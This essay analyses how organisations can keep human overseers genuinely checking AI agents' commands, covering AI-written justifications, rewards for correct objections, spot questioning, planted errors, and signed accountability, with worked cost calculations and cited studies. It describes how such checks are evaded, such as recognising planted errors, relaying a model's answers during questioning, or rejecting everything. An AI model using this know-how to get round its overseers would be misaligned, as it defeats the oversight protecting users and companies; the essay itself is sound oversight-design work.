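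By the spring and summer of 2024, the advantage had fallen from $26 to about $15. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals in the earlier period. The AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower on average, so a high score no longer suggested effort. Scores also stopped predicting five-star results. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted those results almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

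Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to simulate hiring without any written signal. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to good proposals, whereas the simulation gives them none. It also leaves out any effect of AI on how well people do the jobs.

The same change would undermine many written attestations. In an earlier example, a stake of $86 was enough to make review worthwhile because a ratifier had to spend $8 of effort inventing the details of an answer. If reviewers and ratifiers both have a model write the answer for almost nothing, the stake has to be $286. If the model's answers also pass the check 90% of the time instead of 60%, the stake has to be $2,000.

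When a model makes justifications easier to write, a manager might respond by asking for more explanation. Stephenson predicts that judges do this when an agency gets better at writing explanations, so the agency gains no lasting advantage. But this works only if a better explanation still takes more effort than a worse one. A model can write ten pages almost as easily as one, so asking for longer justifications will mostly just give the manager more to read.

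AI does not always make writing less informative. The economist Bo Cowgill explains why in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode by Benzell and Fradkin about his paper of the same name with Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernández-Lagos. In the paper's theory, the effect depends on whether AI tends to improve applications more for people who are more skilled without it. Employers learn less if AI mainly helps weak candidates sound like strong ones. But if it helps strong candidates more, the gap between them widens and employers should want everyone to use it. For example, Cowgill says a trained artist may know how to get much better pictures from an image generator than a novice can.

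Using AI to write a justification helps ratifiers, who approve an action without examining it, more than it helps reviewers. It spares ratifiers from inventing the details, but saves only a few seconds for reviewers, who already know what to write. Cowgill suggests that tests with more room for excellent answers may favour skilled people. For example, an organisation could ask overseers to demonstrate, on a copy of the database, the worst thing a command could do. Someone who understands the business might direct an AI model to a problem that a ratifier would never think of. But this advantage shrinks as models get better at finding such problems unaided, and Cowgill concedes that AI may already be good enough at mathematics to solve problems for anyone.

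Another idea is to add a task that proves a human made an effort, like the tedious puzzles economists use in experiments on motivation. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight of these tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. The models' average accuracy was 100% at adding numbers, 94% at decoding letters and 77% at reading distorted text, but 37% at copying strings of symbols, 27% at counting zeros in a grid and 25% at small sudoku puzzles.

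The best single models got 82.5% of all answers right, and 20 attempts at a task cost less than $0.25 on average. A participant who chose the best model for each task would have got 93% right, including at least 75% on each of the three hardest. At a typical payment of $0.25 per correct answer, using any of the models would have been profitable. Newer models nearly always did better than older ones in the same price range, so the tasks these models did poorly on are unlikely to stay hard for long. Even if no model could solve a puzzle, a correct answer would show only that the developer had solved it, because a task such as counting zeros doesn't require reading the command.

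### Paying for objections that prove right

An organisation could pay overseers only for objections that turn out to be correct, regardless of how well they are written. The overseer names a fault, and someone else investigates whether it is real. A correct objection is useful to the organisation whether a person or an AI found the fault, which is not true of good writing alone.

The rewards have to be large because faults are rare. Suppose again that 2% of actions are harmful, a reviewer spots 80% of them and a review takes $6 of effort. The reviewer catches a harmful action in 1.6% of reviews, so the reward for each catch has to be $6 / 0.016 = $375. If only 0.2% of actions were harmful, the reward would have to be $3,750.

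An overseer could also object to everything. If mistaken objections were free and the company paid for any objection to a harmful action, they would earn 0.02 × 375 = $7.50 per action without reading anything, more than the $6 a reviewer earns on average. Charging $10 for each mistaken objection would turn that into an average loss of $2.30, while an honest overseer would still gain by objecting whenever they thought they had at least a 3% chance of being right. Requiring each objection to name the fault also helps, because someone who objects to everything would have to guess what is wrong.

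The company also has to pay for the investigations. If reviewers raise nine false alarms for each real catch, and an engineer paid $60 an hour spends an hour investigating each objection, the investigations cost $600 per catch, more than the reward. The investigator should not belong to the team that wants the action to run, because that team gains by dismissing objections.

Developers could still cheat in some ways. A developer who directs the agent could steer it into a mistake and collect the reward for finding it, or share rewards with a friendly investigator. They could also have another model look for faults. The company might not mind, since it would still learn about the faults, but it would have no evidence that the developer had looked at anything.

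Rewards for correct objections also reveal little about any particular approval. A diligent reviewer with the abilities assumed here has about a 45% chance of catching nothing in 50 reviews, and their record would then look the same as that of someone who had clicked through all 50.

### Asking the overseer in person

A company can test what the developer overseeing the AI knows by talking to them. It picks approvals at random, and a colleague calls the developer within a minute or so, before the command runs. The colleague might ask what else reads the column, what will happen to next month's invoices and how to undo the change, then follow up on the answers. A developer who merely ratified the command may manage the first answer with a prepared text but will struggle with a question that depends on that answer.

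Suppose the company questions people about one approval in 50, and reviewers pass 90% of the time while ratifiers pass 20%. A review takes $10 of effort, and both groups spend the same time answering. The review condition then requires a stake of 10 / (0.02 × 0.70) = $714. Reviewers would lose an average of $1.43 per approval because they sometimes fail the questions.

Penalising only those who fail two separate sets of questions would be much fairer. If the results are independent, reviewers fail both sets 1% of the time, while ratifiers fail both 64% of the time. The necessary stake rises slightly to $794, but the average loss to a careful reviewer falls to about 16 cents.

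If the call takes each person ten minutes and the questioner needs half an hour to study the action first, one session costs about $50 at $60 an hour. Spread over 50 approvals, that is $1 each. The delay may matter more than the money, because the command has to wait while the questioner prepares and makes the call. The company can't hold the conversation the next day, because someone who answers a hundred prompts a day will have forgotten most of them, and careful people would start to fail.

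A ratifier could still wait to read the command until the phone rings. Reading it then would protect the company from a fault in that command but not in the other 49, so the questions should start immediately and the developer should answer without looking at the screen. A model listening to the call could supply answers through an earpiece, which is hard to rule out when people work remotely. A developer who knows the system well may pass without having opened the request. Colleagues may also question each other leniently because they know they will be questioned too.

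Some people explain themselves badly under pressure, especially in a second language, so a nervous reviewer can sound like a ratifier. These pass rates are invented, so a company would need to measure its own by questioning people who have studied an action and people who have never seen it.

Follow-up questions can also reveal a lack of competence, which written reasons easily hide. The developer who approved Go code after reading every line could have described what each line appeared to do, and a model could have polished the description. But the developer might not have been able to say what a particular function does when its input is empty. In that case, the company should find a reviewer who knows Go, because penalising the developer for carelessness would not help them judge the code.

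## Planted errors

Paying overseers for objections that prove right is expensive, mainly because they rarely have anything to object to. An organisation can avoid this problem by planting errors. It mixes commands it knows to be bad with the real ones, doesn't tell the overseer which they are, and records whether the overseer rejects them. An overseer who rejects most of the planted errors and few sound commands is probably examining most requests, and the organisation can learn this without waiting for a real accident.

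### Why accuracy becomes expensive to pay for

In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a "human-AI contracting paradox". As an AI system becomes more reliable, more of an overseer's effort goes into checking correct work, and the employer has to pay more to keep them checking. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational organisation may then adopt less AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

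Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI system's output is wrong with probability p. An overseer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost of c(e). If the output is wrong, the overseer finds and corrects the mistake with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − p + pq(e). The employer can't see the overseer's effort, so the employer bases pay on results.

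Suppose it pays R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the overseer's expected pay at the rate Rpq′(e), where q′(e) is how fast the chance of catching a mistake rises with effort. It raises their costs at the rate c′(e). The overseer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so the employer has to set

R = c′(e) / (p q′(e))

Yin and colleagues show that if pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Halving the error rate therefore at least doubles the necessary pay.

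Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 dollars, and the overseer is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average pay. The formula becomes R = e/p. An effort of 0.8 catches 80% of the AI's mistakes and costs the overseer 32 cents per task. To get that effort, the employer has to pay $8 per correct output if the AI errs one time in ten, and $800 if it errs one time in a thousand. Almost none of the $800 rewards effort, because an overseer who approves everything would collect an average of $799.20 per task, compared with $799.84 for one who makes the effort.

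Ordinary spot checks don't help. If the employer checks one output in ten and pays only for checked outputs that are correct, each reward has to be ten times as large, so average pay stays the same. When a system is nearly perfect, most randomly checked outputs were right before the overseer saw them. In the review condition, s − π (the difference between a reviewer's and a ratifier's chance of passing) equals pq(e), which shrinks along with p.

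Yin and colleagues derive a lower bound on a risk-neutral overseer's expected pay under more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for exceeding an accuracy target. The bound applies to every rule that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less for greater accuracy. It grows with log(1/p), where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the bound for linear pay rises a hundredfold.

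However, the proof of the logarithmic bound requires one fixed payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can spend much less by paying for batches. If p is 0.001, the employer could offer $977 for 1,000 outputs without a single error. The overseer's best choice is again an effort of 0.8, which earns the payment about 82% of the time, so the employer pays an average of 80 cents per task instead of $800. But the employer has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, and about one careful overseer in five gets nothing for the whole batch. Pay in the model also can't be negative, so the result doesn't cover penalties for bad outcomes.

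Other research supports the idea that better AI weakens the motive to check. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved with practice.

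### Paying for planted errors instead

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make the AI's output wrong on purpose in a random fraction ρ of tasks, and to pay a bonus b whenever the overseer corrects one of these. The overseer can't tell which tasks are planted, so they have to choose their effort without knowing. They add effort until

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is how much the overseer values the bonus, which is b for a risk-neutral person. The left side is the chance that the task is planted, times μ(b), times the extra chance of catching the error that a little more effort gives. The right side is the burden of that extra effort, and neither side includes the AI's own error rate.

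In the worked example, the condition becomes ρb = e, where ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors, b is the bonus per catch and e is the reviewer's effort. With planted errors in 5% of tasks, an effort of 0.8 requires a bonus of 0.8/0.05 = $16. The reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors, so the employer pays the bonus on 5% × 80% = 4% of tasks, an average of 64 cents per task.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per task | Bonus per planted error caught | Average bonus per task |
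|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $16 | $0.64 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $16 | $0.64 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | $16 | $0.64 |

These sums leave out the cost of making planted tasks. But the employer knows the right answer to each one in advance, so it can tell whether the overseer was correct without investigating.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real datasets, including a survey of how Americans viewed the candidates' messages after the 2020 election. The workers were simulated and responded to pay as the model assumes. On the survey data, the scheme achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money. It still did better than the alternatives when the workers responded to pay only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. These results support the mathematics but aren't evidence of how people would behave.

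The worker in the model has to supply the right answer, but an overseer only has to say yes or no, so they could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. Suppose a review takes $6 of effort and catches 80% of faults. With 5% planted errors, the bonus has to be $6/(0.05 × 0.8) = $150 per catch, however rare real faults are. To deter blanket rejections, the company can charge for mistaken ones or require the overseer to name the fault, as with rewards for correct objections. The company often won't know whether a rejected command was sound, so it could plant some known-good commands too.

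### Why people miss rare faults

Planted errors may also work for a reason that has little to do with pay. They make errors more common, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with artificial baggage images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports.

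Professionals show the same weakness. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast cancer cases in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% in a set where it was common. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

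*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the published literature may exaggerate the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses more to inattention, based on an experiment with 60 people. On either account, an overseer can miss a rare fault that they would recognise if faults were common, so more training may not help.

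Bonuses alone may not overcome this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that a target's frequency mattered more than its reward. Planting errors changes both. The study, like nearly all of this research, tested visual search.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the effect of frequency in four experiments in which students looked for a letter among similar ones. Each target letter appeared in about 10% of the real trials. Adding planted trials that always contained a target helped the students find more real targets, with no detectable increase in false alarms. In the last experiment, they found 74% of real targets with the planted trials and 69% without.

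But the benefit was narrow. In an experiment where students looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that the planted trials had mainly redirected students' attention. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but they did not inspect more shapes overall.

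Chen and Howe (2016) had less encouraging results with imitation mammograms in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared the usual practice in Victoria, Australia, where two people read each image, with using one reader per image and adding many planted targets. The total workload was the same. The researchers told participants about the plants, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With the plants, readers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 13 people read images under both arrangements, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

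The studies may differ on false alarms because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, whereas a blurred disc may or may not be a tumour. Some bad commands are as easy to recognise as the T, such as one that deletes the production database. Others require judgement, and an overseer who expects more faults will presumably also see more of them in sound commands.

The timing of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only after planted trials, and it seemed to help with the letter they planted less often. A company should therefore tell overseers at once when they catch or miss a plant, but not confirm every correct approval of a routine command.

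### What airports have learned

Airport security has used planted errors for years. A system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, and reveals to the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their catch rate falls below a minimum.

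Screeners catch most of these images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at one European airport and cites rates of about 80% to 90% elsewhere. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose and screeners found their work more engaging at airports that adopted the system. Independent evidence is scarce because the performance data are classified.

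Screeners who catch 88% of projected threats may not catch 88% of real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport. After adjusting for the mix of hits and misses in the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or float at odd angles. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would put them. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn these signs can score well by looking for bad image editing.

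*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure probably comes from a different kind of test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough that a company should hesitate to quote its catch rate on planted errors as its catch rate on real ones.

### Building plants into an approval system

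A planted command must never run, even if the overseer approves it. Anthropic's tester study met this requirement by swapping the text of one permission prompt, and a permanent system can work similarly. The software that displays prompts holds back the agent's real command and shows the planted text, but never sends that text to be run. Once the overseer answers, the software reveals the plant and shows the real command for a separate decision. The plant also needs a label in the log, or a manager might later mistake it for a real incident.

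A careful overseer may paste a planted command into their own terminal to see what it does, so the command should be harmless there too. For example, it could name decoy tables that look real but hold no customer data. The system also has to reveal immediately that the error was planted, before an alarmed developer shuts down a server or wakes a colleague.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The company can alter a sound output, for example by removing the date limit from a command that deletes old test accounts, so that it deletes every test account. This is easy to do in bulk, but the changes may not resemble an agent's natural mistakes. The company can also reuse genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. These are realistic, but the company needs a stock of them, and overseers may remember the famous ones. Mixing the two kinds makes planted errors harder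 to recognise.

Planted errors needn't match real ones perfectly. They can be easy to fix, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading as finding natural errors. The problem arises when overseers can recognise a plant without reading it properly. Yin and colleagues show that, in that case, effort on a real task depends on how likely the overseer thinks it is that the task is planted, and this belief replaces ρ in the condition.

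Suppose that overseers in the worked example recognise half of the plants at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks are planted, so effort falls from 0.8 to about 0.41. The overseers catch all of the obvious plants and 41% of the others, so the company records a catch rate of about 71%, but they catch only 41% of the AI's real errors. If they could recognise every plant, the company would record a catch rate of 100% and the overseers would put no effort into real tasks.

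To test whether planted commands are recognizable, a company can show people a mixture of planted and real commands for a few seconds each and ask which are planted. If people do better than chance, they are noticing some difference between the planted commands and the real ones.

The right rate of planted errors depends on how overseers feel about risk and what their time costs. A risk-neutral overseer responds equally to a $16 bonus when 5% of the actions are planted and an $8 bonus when 10% are, and the average payment is the same. A higher rate suits overseers who dislike relying on rare bonuses, but it takes more of their time. At 5%, an overseer reviews roughly one planted error for every 19 real actions. If each review takes $6 worth of effort, this adds about 32 cents to the cost of each real action.

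More plants also provide more evidence. At the 5% rate, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see two or three plants. A reviewer who catches 80% of plants would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so someone who approves everything should be detectable within days. Estimating a catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 plants, or nearly five months.

A rate high enough to motivate people may still be too low to make faults feel common. Planted errors made up one trial in six in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and about two in five in Chen and Howe's. Few companies would accept that much extra work, and nobody has shown that a rate of 5% is enough to counter the rare-target effect.

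### Where planted errors fail

Overseers may become good at catching only the kinds of fault that the company plants. This happened to the students in Becker and colleagues' study, and Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which showing people a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. A company that plants only deletion commands could make its overseers slower to notice a command that sends customer data to the wrong address. It can vary the planted faults, and Becker and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a wide enough mixture might prompt people to search for a whole category, such as weapons.

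A company can weigh the cost of false rejections against the benefit of catching more dangerous actions. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that planting errors raises the catch rate from 14% to 50% but also makes overseers reject 6% of sound actions instead of 3%. They catch 36 more dangerous actions and reject 297 more sound ones, or about eight for each extra catch. If each false rejection wastes $5 of someone's time, each extra catch costs about $41, which is cheap if the action would have damaged live accounts. That cost rises tenfold if dangerous actions are ten times rarer and the number of false rejections stays the same.

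A developer could also score well by pasting every command into another AI model and rejecting whatever it flags. To prevent this, the company could use only planted errors that its own automated check misses, but Anthropic's testers almost never caught the commands that Anthropic's check had missed. If the planted errors were that hard to catch, the company could learn little from a low score about whether the developer had tried.

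When an overseer misses a planted error, the company can't tell whether they failed to look or failed to understand. It can find out by testing overseers on similar commands outside their normal work, with plenty of time and a warning that several are faulty. If an overseer catches 90% of the errors in the test and 30% in daily work, the problem is mostly engagement. If they catch 30% in both, they need training or a different job. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning, so overseers could well do poorly even under good conditions.

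Some people will resent their employer deceiving them, and may start treating every alarming prompt as a test. The company can reduce the deception by announcing the policy and keeping only the timing secret. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because they thought professional radiologists would be impossible to deceive, and the images still changed how people searched. Yin and colleagues call for fair wages and transparent policies when companies use such schemes. A company can also respond to early misses with a break or training before it attaches money or discipline to them. The airport research suggests that some people enjoy the work more when it includes planted items, though a developer who wants to finish a task may feel differently from a screener whose whole job is searching.

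A catch rate describes a person's habits over many prompts, so it can't prove that they examined a particular command. A company could also inflate the rate by planting obvious errors, then advertise the result. A customer or regulator should ask who created the planted errors and how often people catch them at a glance.

Faults that nobody has thought of are the hardest to plant. A collection of past mistakes includes only those that somebody noticed, and an AI model asked to invent new ones may overlook the same kinds of mistake as the agent. A company can get some idea of how well overseers catch unfamiliar faults by holding back a few kinds and recording the catch rate the first time it plants each. If people catch 80% of familiar plants but 20% of new ones, the 20% figure is a better guide to how often they will catch a kind of mistake the agent has never made before.

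## Sign-off that puts something at stake

Holding someone answerable for the commands they approve also covers faults the company didn't think to plant. If the developer signs each approval by name and loses a $5,000 bonus when a command they approved damages customer accounts, they have a reason to read every command. That reason is stronger when the penalty is larger and the company is more likely to impose it.

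### What the overseer stands to lose

An overseer can stake a name, a licence, money or future work. In rough terms, the options compare like this:

| Stake | What the overseer loses | Who decides | Chance that a bad approval comes to light | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named signature | Standing with colleagues and clients | Anyone who sees the name | Easy to trace once someone notices the damage | Days to years |
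| Professional licence | The right to practise | A disciplinary board | Low, as it usually takes a complaint | Months to years |
| Personal legal liability | Money, or liberty in a criminal case | A court | Low, as someone has to bring a case and prove it | Years |
| Bond or withheld bonus | A deposit or deferred pay | The employer, or whoever holds the deposit | High if the company checks results before paying | Until the payment date |
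| Tracked reputation | Promotion and future work | Employers and clients | Low for one approval, higher for a pattern | Months to years |

Few software developers hold a licence, so the threat of losing one matters mainly where an agent works for a doctor, a lawyer or a civil engineer. Legal liability is often a weaker threat than it looks, because in many countries employers normally pay for damage that employees carelessly cause at work, and professionals whom clients can sue usually buy insurance. A court also can't collect more than a person owns. A bond avoids that limit because the overseer pays it in advance, but few people would deposit a year's salary to keep a job approving commands.

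A ratifier can sign as easily as a reviewer, so a signature is useful mainly because it makes the other losses possible. It has to be hard to forge or disown, and cryptography can make it so.

### Why a frightening penalty can weigh very little

The review condition, f(s − π)V ≥ k + a_R − a_N, also covers penalties for damage. V is now the penalty, and the outcome takes the place of the check. The overseer pays only if several things happen in turn, so the calculation needs these quantities:

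- p is the share of commands that are faulty.
- q is the catch rate of an overseer who reviews.
- h is the chance that a faulty command does harm once it runs.
- n is the chance that someone notices the harm.
- t is the chance that someone traces it to this approval.

A ratifier pays the penalty with probability p × h × n × t, and a reviewer with probability p × (1 − q) × h × n × t. Signing costs both the same, so reviewing pays when

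p × q × h × n × t × V ≥ k

Suppose 1% of commands are faulty and a review catches 60% of them. Half of the faulty commands do harm, someone notices 80% of the harm, and the company traces half of that to the right approval. Reviewing then lowers the chance of a penalty by 0.12 percentage points, which makes a $5,000 penalty worth $6 per approval. If a review takes $10 of time, the developer does better to ratify and hope. The penalty has to reach $8,333 before reviewing pays, or $83,333 if only one command in a thousand is faulty. (This is incentive collapse again, with penalties in place of rewards.)

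Delay weakens the penalty further. If the damage takes two years to surface and 30% of developers leave each year, only 49% will still be there to lose a bonus, so the amount at stake has to rise from $8,333 to about $17,000.

Reputation has the same problem. On these assumptions, a ratifier averages two traced failures per 1,000 approvals and a reviewer averages 0.8. After 1,000 approvals, about one ratifier in seven would have no traced failures and about one reviewer in five would have at least two, so an employer who judged people on these records would often promote the wrong one.

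People don't always calculate like this. A developer who has just seen a colleague dismissed may read everything for a month, whatever the odds.

### Punishing bad results or skipped steps

A company can instead penalise overseers for skipping part of the review, whether or not anything went wrong. In an earlier example, the company asked overseers a hard-to-guess question about the command in one approval out of ten. A stake of $118 was then enough to justify a $10 review, compared with $8,333 here.

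Careful reviewers also lose less money under the question scheme. They lose an average of 59 cents per approval because they sometimes fail checks despite having done the work. Under the penalty for damage, they lose an average of $6.67 per approval, because each approval carries a 1 in 1,250 chance of losing $8,333.

A large advantage of penalizing approvers for damage is that the company doesn't need to know what a good review looks like. A developer who remembers that the invoice job uses an old column has a reason to look into it even if no checklist mentions invoices, whereas someone accountable only for completing a checklist can stop once it's done.

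But a penalty for damage also gives people a reason to hide it. Grigorev published a detailed account of how his course platform disappeared, which other developers could learn from. An employee who would lose $8,333 by reporting an accident might keep quiet, which lowers n and leaves the fault unfixed.

Psychological research mostly supports asking approvers how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, and found that it sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose view they don't know. That audience must also be well informed,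 care about accuracy and ask about the process rather than the outcome.

Accountability to an audience with known preferences can have the opposite effect. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led people to emphasize what their colleagues and clients would accept over the most accurate information. Similarly, a developer who answers to a manager with a deadline may learn to approve the AI's actions.

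The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the act is wilful.

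Punishing only knowing falsehoods spares honest mistakes, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid finding out about problems. The statements that they reviewed the report and tested the controls partly close that gap, because an executive who did neither would know the statements were false. An approval form could borrow this wording. It is hard to tell whether certification improved companies' accounts, because the same law also created a new audit regulator and required outside audits of internal controls.

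### When auditors had to give their names

Auditing provides better evidence because two countries introduced named auditors in different ways. An audit opinion also resembles an approval because investors rely on it without watching the work.

Since 2009 the partner who leads an audit in Britain has had to sign the report personally as well as on behalf of the firm. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared British companies' accounts in the years before and after the change in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013). They found a fall in abnormal accruals, which are unusually large adjustments for money not yet received or paid and can be a sign of manipulated profits. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose significantly.

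The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more careful, but comparisons with American and other European companies gave broadly similar results. Carcello and Li suggest that partners who feel more accountable have their teams do more work, according to an excerpt in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*. Higher fees are consistent with that explanation.

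In 2009, the American audit regulator considered requiring lead partners to sign audit reports in their own names. It argued that "the act of signing itself" would make partners feel more accountable, as certification does for executives. Accounting firms replied that partners already guarded their reputations and that signatures would expose them to lawsuits. Since January 2017, firms have instead named the lead partner in a separate online form, which they may file up to 35 days after the report first appears in an official filing. The partner still signs the report with only the firm's name.

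Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared companies' first audits under this rule with their audits a year earlier. Several measures of quality had improved, and fees had risen. The researchers then compared these changes with those at two other groups of companies. The first had already been naming their partner at shareholder meetings, and the second had auditors who signed just before the rule took effect. Relative to these groups, eight of nine measures showed no significant change, and an effect larger than a third of a standard deviation was unlikely for any of the eight. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Fees rose about 4% relative to the first group, but not significantly relative to the second.

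*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an earlier version of that study compared companies only with their own previous year, so a general trend could have produced the same result. A company that starts requiring signatures on AI approvals should therefore introduce them in some teams first and compare those teams with the rest.

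The British results may look stronger because signing personally affects people more than being named on a form. Another possible explanation is that American partners already faced more lawsuits and stricter inspections, so disclosure added little to what they stood to lose. An agent's log usually already records who clicked "Yes", so adding a box marked "signed by" would make little difference too.

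Investors also seem to have made little use of the names. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. A reputation is a real stake only if the people who hand out future work consider it, and even then it can create unwelcome incentives. In a theoretical model by Deng, Kim and Ye, publicly named partners cut their fees aggressively to advance their careers.

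### Accountability and automated advice

Experiments can show more directly whether accountability makes people check a machine. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how poorly people check without it. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments never were.

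The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of those, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses over the whole task, about 89 compared with 84, so an employer looking only at total scores would have seen an improvement.

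Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found significantly less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for accuracy or overall performance, and these students also missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This makes it less likely that the earlier result arose only because conscientious people tend to feel accountable.

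*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated military task, in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors unless they were accountable for their work.

These results are encouraging because the participants expected only to have to explain themselves, which is a much smaller threat than losing a licence. But they were students in short sessions, and the flying task had six contradictory instructions in 100 events. A developer who sees one bad command in a thousand and hasn't been questioned for months may not feel as accountable.

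### Overseers who reject everything

Penalties for bad approvals, like bonuses for catching planted errors, can tempt an overseer to reject every request without reading it. An overseer who is penalized for bad approvals and gains nothing from good ones does best by rejecting everything.

Suppose the penalty is $10,000 and the other figures are as before. Approving everything costs the overseer an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = $20 per request, where 0.2 is the chance that a fault does harm that the company notices and traces. Reviewing costs $10 in time and $8 in penalties for missed faults. Rejecting everything costs nothing, so it is the overseer's cheapest option. The table shows two remedies, assuming that reviewers approve every sound action.

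| The overseer's policy | Penalty only | Penalty, plus $20 for each sound action approved | Penalty, plus $200 for each wrongful rejection found by rechecking one rejection in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | $0 | $0 | −$19.80 |
| Approve everything | −$20 | −$0.20 | −$20 |
| Review | −$18 | $1.80 | −$18 |

Sharing the gains makes review the best choice. The extra $20 goes equally to people who review and people who approve everything, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to review. Charging for wrongful rejections also makes review the best choice, but every option then loses money, so nobody would volunteer. The company would have to add a fixed fee of at least $18 per request, which it can pay whether the reviewer approves or rejects. The company would also need someone to recheck the rejected actions. In both cases, the ranking of the options stays the same if reviewers wrongly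 reject 3% of sound actions.

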